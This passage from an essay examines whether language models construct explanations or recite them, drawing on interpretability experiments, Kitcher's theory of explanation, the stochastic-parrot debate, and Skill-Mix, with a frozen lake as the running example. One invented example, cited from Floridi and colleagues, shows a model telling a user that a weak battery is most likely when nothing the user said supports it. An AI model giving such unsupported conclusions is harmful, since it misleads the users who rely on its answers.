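Finding the right intermediate step inside a model doesn't prove that the model worked out its answer. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two artificial tasks, with about 5% of the training answers deliberately wrong. One task was adding four-digit numbers, and the other was answering questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer "Helen", a model has to combine the facts that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has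 a crush on Helen. No rule leads to the wrong answers, so a model can reproduce them only by memorizing them.

The models first learned the rule, which let them answer new questions correctly, and then learned to reproduce the wrong answers in their training data. Partway through training, the addition model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums whose training answers were wrong, and only later switched to the memorized digits.

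Even then, the model still computed the correct answers. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a layer's numbers into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. One layer before the end, the correct first digit was the top choice for about 50% of these sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. (Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time.) In the final layer, the correct digit was the top choice for about 0% and the memorized digit for about 100%.

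In the task about people, the researchers removed the information about Adam's mentor from the model's internal numbers. Memorized wrong answers to the question about Adam became much less probable, even though recalling them doesn't require that information. The probability of correctly computed answers fell even more. Recall and computation also used many of the same parts of the model.

For addition, the researchers could see how the model had fitted a memorized answer into its existing method. It had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is 7564. On this sum, the activity of one neuron that helped with addition fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, although its overall pattern across other sums stayed largely the same. When the researchers restored the earlier activity across whole layers of neurons, the model lost most of its memorized answers but still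 added correctly.

These results make removal experiments hard to interpret. If removing an intermediate step weakens an answer, the model may have used the step to work out the answer or to retrieve a memorized one. Swapping in a different step is more informative. If replacing Drew with someone who has a crush on Kim changes the answer to "Kim", the model is probably using the step to work out the answer. If the answer were memorized, the swap would more likely only make it less probable. So the change from Austin to Sacramento is better evidence of computation than the effect of suppressing Dallas.

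The models had only four or eight layers, and larger ones might behave differently. The wrong answers made the switch from computation to memory visible. But with the ordinary lake question, the recalled and computed answers would agree, so the same switch could happen without changing the model's preferred answer.

### Removing what the model memorized

Another approach is to remove memorized text from a model and see what it can still do. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this by measuring how sharply the loss rises when the weights change, the same kind of curvature that influence functions use.

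Suppose one change to the weights raises the loss by 5 on a single memorized passage and has no effect on 999 others, so the average rise is 0.005. Another change raises the loss by 0.1 on all 1,000 passages, so the average rise is 0.1, twenty times as high. The loss averaged over many passages therefore looks flat when we vary the weights that support one memorized text, and curved when we vary those the model uses for most texts.

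The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They split some of its weight matrices into components and ranked them from most to least curved. In one layer, the flatter half responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. They then deleted the flattest components.

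| Ability | After the deletion |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | Much weaker |
| Answering factual questions from memory | Worse |
| Arithmetic | Worse |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | Largely unchanged |
| Logical reasoning | Largely unchanged, sometimes better |

The test for recitation was whether the model, given 64 tokens of a training passage, continued with the exact next 48. The deletion also suppressed recitation of passages it had not specifically targeted, and was much better at this than an earlier method.

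The damage to arithmetic could mean that the model had memorized many sums, or that exact calculation depends on specialized weights that most text doesn't use. Merullo and colleagues favor the view that arithmetic relies on such weights, whether or not the model has memorized the particular sums. Their method therefore separates narrowly used weights from widely used ones, which isn't quite the same as separating recitation from construction.

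This would make the result hard to interpret for a lake explanation. If the edited model could no longer explain the ice, it might have lost a stored explanation or only the figure of 4°C, which it would also need to construct an explanation. A tester could ask again with the densities and temperatures included in the question. If the model then explained the ice correctly, the deletion had probably removed the facts and left the reasoning intact.

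*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) looks for the difference between reasoning and memorization in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. It claims that one direction in these numbers controls the balance between the two, similar to the directions other researchers found for "valid" and "true". But the study defines memorization as poor generalization in reasoning, which can have other causes, such as the extra difficulty of an unfamiliar task, so this direction may not identify recitation.

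A measure can also work for a whole model but fail for individual items. Merullo and colleagues studied memorization in aggregate, not for single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a related measure for image generators indicated when a model had begun to memorize its training images, but not how many copies of a particular image it had trained on. To judge one explanation of a frozen lake, researchers would need a measure that works for individual explanations.

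### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models usually run several mechanisms in parallel for the same task. These mechanisms, which they call a "motley mix", range from verbatim memory and crude shortcuts to circuits that carry out a general method.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92, while others compute its last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. Their combined output is 95. Claude also uses at least two mechanisms to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes several sports more likely, while another responds to the name and specifically promotes basketball.

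A model may both recite and construct the same part of an explanation. Suppose a model is choosing between "surface" and "bottom" as the place where ice first forms, and that recall adds 3 points in favor of "surface", a calculation from densities adds 2, and other influences subtract 1. "Surface" wins by 4 points. It would still win by 1 without recall and by 2 without the calculation. Either mechanism would have been enough, so there is no single answer to whether the model recited or constructed the word.

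If researchers could switch off each mechanism separately, they could distinguish four cases:

| | Still correct without the calculation | Wrong without the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct without recall | Either is enough | The model needs the calculation |
| Wrong without recall | The model needs recall | The model needs both |

The top right case would be the best evidence of construction, and the bottom left would be the best evidence of recitation. However, *Reason to Rote* suggests that switching off one mechanism may damage the other, because they can share parts. The calculation will also need some recalled facts, such as how water's density changes with temperature, so "without recall" has to mean without recalling the stored explanation.

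Beckmann and Queloz conclude that finding a circuit that applies a sound principle isn't enough to trust a model on every question, because cruder mechanisms may override the circuit on some of them. They cite a circuit researchers found that follows the logical form of syllogisms, but which mechanisms that respond to the content override. A model could likewise have a sound method for working with densities and still give the familiar answer about an altered lake because recall was stronger.

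People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. Their view may underrate models that check their work in a long chain of written reasoning, which most of these experiments did not examine.

### From one word to a paragraph

Most of this evidence comes from very short answers. The Dallas question needs one word, and Du and colleagues analyzed only the first token of each answer. An explanation of the frozen lake might have 60 tokens. Once the model has written that water is densest at 4°C, it can use that sentence in the next step, whether it recalled the figure or worked it out. A complete trace would have to show how each step uses the earlier text, and nobody seems to have published one for an explanation of this length.

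Current methods are far from making this routine. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If five key words in an explanation each had an independent one-in-four chance of yielding a useful graph, all five would do so only about once in a thousand times. The chances are probably not independent, but the missing graphs would still add up. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

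A more realistic experiment would test one step. Researchers could ask a model to complete "The first ice on a lake forms at the" and look for features that represent ice as less dense than water. They could then replace these with features for "denser", taken from a sentence about a stone in a pond. If the answer changed from "surface" to "bottom", it would depend on the representation of density. But the model might have recalled a stored answer to "What if ice sank?" instead of working out a new one.

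To check this, the researchers could make the same replacement while the model explained other cases, including the invented liquid vorrel and its solid, tesk. If the model then put tesk at the bottom of its basin, oil beneath vinegar and cream beneath milk, the three answers would probably depend on a shared representation of density. That would satisfy Davies's criterion for the step from lower density to floating, but the researchers would still have to test separately how the model arrived at the claim that the lake stops turning over near 4°C.

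## Whether recombining learned fragments counts as constructing an explanation

Suppose researchers found that a single representation of density controls a model's explanations of why ice floats on a lake, oil on vinegar and cream on milk. A critic could accept this result and still object that the model had only combined pieces it had learned from other people's writing.

Most human explanations also reuse learned pieces. A physics teacher who explains why lakes freeze from the top down did not discover that water is densest near 4°C or that ice floats, and probably learned from a book how these facts fit together. If reuse ruled out construction, almost nobody would have constructed an explanation. Reuse isn't enough for construction either, since anyone can paste together sentences from three web pages without checking whether they fit. The disagreement is therefore about how the pieces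 must be combined for an explanation to count as constructed.

### Explaining with a small stock of patterns

In *Explanatory Unification*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1981) developed the view that scientists explain by unifying, deriving many different facts by reusing the same few patterns of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, an argument pattern has three parts. A *schematic argument* is a series of sentences with letters in place of some of the words. *Filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter. A *classification* records which sentences are premises, which are conclusions, and which rules of inference connect them.

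Here is a schematic argument for the lake:

1. *A* is less dense than the *B* around it.
2. Anything less dense than the fluid around it rises, if it is free to move.
3. Therefore *A* gathers at the top of *B*.

The letters can stand for smoke and air, oil and vinegar, or water at 1°C and water at 4°C. The filling instructions would require *B* to be a fluid and *A* to stay separate from it. Without the second requirement, the pattern would also "explain" why alcohol, which is less dense than water, gathers at the top of a bottle of wine, even though it doesn't gather there because it is dissolved.

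A pattern with more restrictions is more *stringent*. Kitcher favors stringent patterns because otherwise the best pattern would be "*P*, therefore *P*", which yields every known fact without explaining any. He prefers the set that yields the most conclusions with the fewest and most stringent patterns, but gives no general formula for weighing these criteria against one another.

On this view, filling in a learned outline counts as explaining, because scientists do the same thing. A model that had learned the density pattern and its filling instructions could explain the lake even if its training data contained nothing about lakes. The wine is a good test of whether a model has learned both, because one that had learned only the three sentences might answer that the top of the bottle is strongest.

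However, the theory is about which arguments explain, not where a speaker got them. A student who reads the density argument aloud from a book gives the same explanation as one who works it out. The patterns also have to be good ones. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. It would be applying learned patterns to new cases, but the patterns would be wrong.

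### The case against

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that a language model stitches together pieces of language it has observed, according to how likely those pieces are to combine and without reference to their meaning. The result seems coherent because readers, who are used to interpreting what other people write, supply the meaning themselves. On this view, if a model writes "Water is densest near 4°C, so the coldest water stays on top", only the reader takes "so" to introduce an effect.

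This argument was about the models of 2021, and Zimmerman and colleagues note that people now apply the phrase to quite different ones. Their study of invented languages is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, which holds that surface patterns explain everything a model does.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval". He contrasts them with databases, which return records exactly as stored. A model rebuilds a likely answer word by word, so the answer may match no text in its training data. Kambhampati accepts that models produce new combinations but denies that they work out whether a combination solves the problem.

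His evidence includes puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 found a correct plan for about 30% of them but did far worse when the researchers renamed the objects and actions, which is good evidence that it depended on familiar words. Later results are less favorable to his view. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), he and his colleagues report that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and about half of the renamed ones.

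In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied how models join steps by breaking problems down into graphs of small calculations. To multiply 23 by 4, for example, you multiply 3 by 4, write down 2 and carry 1, then multiply 2 by 4 and add the 1, which gives 92. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4% with four-digit numbers. GPT-3, which the researchers fine-tuned on many examples, did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Parts of the calculation were more likely to have appeared in a model's training examples when its answer was correct than when it was wrong. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models matched parts of problems they had seen solved, without learning a general method for combining them.

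The failure on larger problems supports this conclusion better than the low scores do. A system that uses a general method and gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup>). It will complete four steps, about as many as the lake explanation needs, 92% of the time. Poor results on long calculations are therefore weak evidence about how a model joins the steps of a short explanation.

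Floridi and colleagues apply the argument to *abduction*, which means reasoning from an effect to something that would explain it, as when you see a wet lawn and infer that it rained. They argue that models don't do this but appear to, because people have written down so many inferences of this kind. In one example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil, and adds that, based on the user's description, the battery is most likely. Floridi and colleagues say the model has learned this last step as a common way to end such an answer. The user has described nothing that would favor the battery over the oil.

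That example shows what a bad join looks like, but Floridi and colleagues made it up, so it isn't evidence of how often models produce one. They argue more broadly that models propose explanations without testing them, and that people have to test them instead. They also say that models tend to offer an explanation even when none is justified, which they call over-abduction. The rates at which models explain nonexistent things support this.

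Much of their remaining argument relies on the fact that models generate text by sampling from learned probabilities. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, because a process that produces probabilities may still calculate something in producing them. Their response to successful models is also hard to test. They suggest that a model that beats people at a reasoning task has seen many similar examples, and they take failure on a variation as a sign that it never understood the task. To make the first suggestion testable, they would need to say how different a problem must be from those examples before success on it counts as evidence against their view.

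They concede that models can "recombine known pieces in novel ways", but prefer to call this statistical inference. They also acknowledge they have not applied philosophical theories of explanation, such as the one based on unification.

### More combinations than the training text can hold

One argument on the other side is that a model can't have read every possible combination because there are too many. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal treat each piece of text as requiring a random combination of a few skills. If a larger model predicts text better, it must be handling more of these combinations correctly. They calculate that a model about ten times larger can combine twice as many skills equally well.

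Dingli Yu, Simran Kaur and colleagues turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). The tester picks several skills at random from a list, along with a topic, and asks the model for a short text about the topic that uses all of them. The skills include metaphor and self-serving bias, and the topics include sewing and dueling. With *N* skills and *T* topics, the number of different requests for *k* skills is

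number of requests = *T* × *N*! / (*k*! × (*N* − *k*)!).

Here *N*! means *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1. Suppose there are 10 skills and 5 topics, and the training text has 10,000 passages. Each skill appears in 5% of the passages and each topic in 2%, all independently. We would then expect 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> passages to match a request for one topic and *k* skills.

| Skills per request | Possible requests | Expected passages for each request | Expected matches in total |
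|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 2 | 225 | 0.5 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.025 | 15 |

A model that can handle half of the requests for two skills, or about 112, might have read an example of nearly every one. Half of the requests for three skills is 300, and we would expect the training text to contain examples of at most 15 of them, so a model that can handle that many must have put together most of the others itself.

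The test had 101 skills and 100 topics, which allows 505,000 possible requests that combine two skills with one topic, and about 7.9 billion that combine five. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The researchers took this as a sign that it was combining skills in ways it had not seen in training, and was therefore more than a stochastic parrot.

The weakest assumption in my table's kind of arithmetic is independence.

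Skills and topics cluster in real text. For example, an essay about dueling is more likely than one about sewing to contain a self-serving account of a quarrel. This clustering makes some combinations much more common than the formula predicts, though it would have to be extreme to cover billions of requests.

A bigger problem with applying Skill-Mix to explanations is that a text can show five skills without connecting them. In a story about sewing, a metaphor in one sentence and a biased excuse in the next don't have to follow from each other, but the causes in an explanation do. Skill-Mix is therefore strong evidence that models produce new combinations, which Kambhampati already accepts, but weak evidence that they can tell which combinations explain something.

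Millière and Buckner describe experiments that control what a model has seen by training it on sentences from a small artificial set and testing it on new ones. Standard models are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence structures, but they fail almost completely when the structure is new, such as a chain of phrases longer than any in training. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks of the test and got much better results after removing them. An explanation that puts a new liquid into the density pattern is like a sentence that uses a known word in a familiar structure, while one that joins several patterns in an unfamiliar order is more like a sentence with a new structure.

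### Patterns inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz base their argument on what researchers have found inside models. They draw on Kitcher and others for the idea that understanding a principle means seeing what unifies many facts. Their main example is the small network that replaced memorized sums with a single method for adding on a clock, which brought thousands of separate facts under one principle.

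Beckmann and Queloz also describe a simpler mechanism, the *induction head*. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael", this mechanism finds the earlier "Michael" and makes the word that followed it, "Jordan", more likely to come next. It works equally well for random strings, so it is a general procedure that takes its content from the text, although Beckmann and Queloz don't think it amounts to understanding a principle.

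Critics call such learned procedures "program templates" or pieces of "procedural knowledge". Beckmann and Queloz reply that a template can itself embody a grasp of structure. They distinguish *crystallized* understanding, which a model acquires in training and then applies, from *fluid* understanding, which is finding a new principle while working on a problem. They accept that models have been weaker at fluid understanding, and cite ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover.

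That weakness has shrunk quickly. The third version of the test consists of games with no instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of about 0.5% among leading models. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard software. The score doesn't show how Astra found the rules, but it is hard to explain if Astra was only retrieving a finished solution.

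The clock network is a much clearer case than any explanation in words because it had one task and researchers could check its method completely. A large model runs many mechanisms in parallel, so finding a unifying mechanism inside the model does not show that this mechanism produced the explanation of the lake.

### Two explanations made from the same sentences

To compare criteria for construction, take four true statements about a freshwater lake in a calm, cold winter:

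1. Fresh water is densest at about 4°C.
2. The coldest water in the lake stays at the surface.
3. The first ice forms at the surface.
4. The ice keeps the cold air from the water below.

A coherent explanation joins the learned fragments with "so": water is densest at 4°C, so the coldest water stays on top, so the ice forms there, so it shields the water below.

The faulty explanation uses the order 1, 3, 4, 2: water is densest at 4°C, so the first ice forms at the surface, so the ice shields the water below, so the coldest water stays at the surface. The last link is wrong, even though the explanation sounds plausible, because the cold layer was there before the ice and can't be a result of it.

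**Do the pieces fit the case?** All four statements are true of the lake, so both explanations pass. A tester has to change the case to find out whether a model selected the pieces because they fit. For a lake as salty as the sea, statement 1 is false, and a model that still includes it has probably chosen it because it often appears in texts about ice. The pieces must also be relevant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person explains that some salt dissolved because a witch had put a hex on it and all hexed salt dissolves. All hexed salt does dissolve, but so does all other salt, so the hex is irrelevant.

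**Are the joins checked?** A check would catch the faulty explanation. On a calm night just before the lake freezes, a thermometer would show water near 0°C at the surface and warmer water below, so the ice can't have caused the cold layer. The coherent explanation passes the same check, but that doesn't show that the model checked it, since the model may have copied joins that a textbook writer had checked. Written reasoning doesn't settle this, because Millière and Buckner report evidence that the logical validity of a model's reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct. This criterion is also demanding for people, who often repeat causal claims they have never examined.

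One test is whether the result changes correctly when a piece of the explanation changes. Suppose someone skims off the ice as soon as it forms. The coherent explanation implies that the coldest water will still stay on top, which is right as long as the lake stays calm. The faulty one implies that the cold layer should disappear along with the ice that supposedly caused it.

Researchers can apply the same criterion inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz describe a network that was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board. When researchers changed a disc in that record, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. But Millière and Buckner add that the network seems to rely on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on one consistent method. A system can therefore respond correctly to many changes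 without relying on a single principle.

A good explanation should not apply where the thing it explains doesn't happen. When a lake as salty as the sea starts to freeze, all its water is at about the same temperature, so there is no colder layer on top. The coherent explanation depends on statement 1, so it doesn't predict a colder layer in this lake. The faulty explanation says the ice directly causes the cold layer, so it wrongly predicts one here, because a salty lake has ice too.

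| Criterion | Coherent explanation | Faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The pieces fit the case | Passes | Passes |
| The joins survive a check | Passes | Fails: the cold layer comes before the ice |
| The result changes correctly | Passes: the cold layer remains without ice | Fails: the cold layer should disappear |
| It excludes what it should | Passes: no cold layer in the salty lake | Fails: predicts one there |

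Kitcher's theory can probably reject the faulty explanation too, as it does with a flagpole and its shadow. You can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher argues that a pattern based on how objects came to be and later changed already accounts for the sizes of all objects, including those without shadows, so a shadow pattern would add no new conclusions. Similarly, the density pattern accounts for cold layers with and without ice, so a pattern that derives them from ice adds no conclusions either.

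The paper *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that this approach can't work because unification alone can't account for the direction of explanation. In the lake example, the faulty explanation is wrong because ice that hasn't formed yet can't hold cold water at the surface, and this would be true no matter how many conclusions each pattern yielded. A tester should therefore check the direction of each link separately, even if a model uses the same patterns across many cases.

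Two of these criteria, surviving a check and excluding the right cases, are mainly signs of a good explanation, which a model may still have recited. Selecting different pieces for a different case and changing the result when a piece changes are better evidence that the model can construct an explanation.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

A sceptic can reply that even a model that passes all four tests may have learned larger patterns from people, including patterns for adjusting an explanation when the facts change. This is a serious possibility, because training on duplicates of some benchmark problems can improve scores on other problems in the same benchmark, but mostly not on related benchmarks. The sceptic can also predict that such a model will fail on cases that require combining fragments in a way unlike any in its training text.

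The best reply to the sceptic is that physicists learned their patterns from people too. If a model picks the right pattern for a new liquid, joins it to others and rejects the cases where it doesn't apply, the sceptic has to say what else a physicist does. On Kitcher's view, using learned patterns well is most of what explaining involves, so the sceptic can't answer just by saying that the model only used learned patterns.

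Several parts of this dispute are factual. Researchers with access to the training text can check whether it contains a particular combination of fragments. They can test whether a model's accuracy falls as cases become less familiar, and whether changing its representation of density changes its conclusion. Bender and colleagues' claim that models combine words without reference to meaning is also partly factual, because it implies that models should do badly when an instruction's meaning conflicts with common word patterns.

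Other parts of the question depend on definitions. Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Paul Boghossian's requirement that someone who draws an inference take the premises to support the conclusion. If constructing an explanation requires this, a model without beliefs can't do it, whatever the experiments above show. Those experiments are relevant on less demanding accounts, which require only general procedures that respond to the structure of a problem, whatever its subject. Floridi and colleagues' preference for "statistical inference" over "reasoning" seems to be partly a choice of definition, since they agree that models combine known pieces in new ways.

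If "constructed" means that the model put the explanation together for the case at hand, recombining learned fragments counts when the model supplied the links between them itself, but not when it retrieved those links along with the fragments. Some cases are borderline. A model may never have read that cold water stays on top of a lake because it is less dense, but may have read the same explanation for smoke, oil and cream. The link is new for lakes but follows a familiar pattern. Whether this counts as construction depends on how the word is defined, so researchers can instead report that the model had read the pattern but not this use of it, and whether it applied the pattern correctly to the new case.
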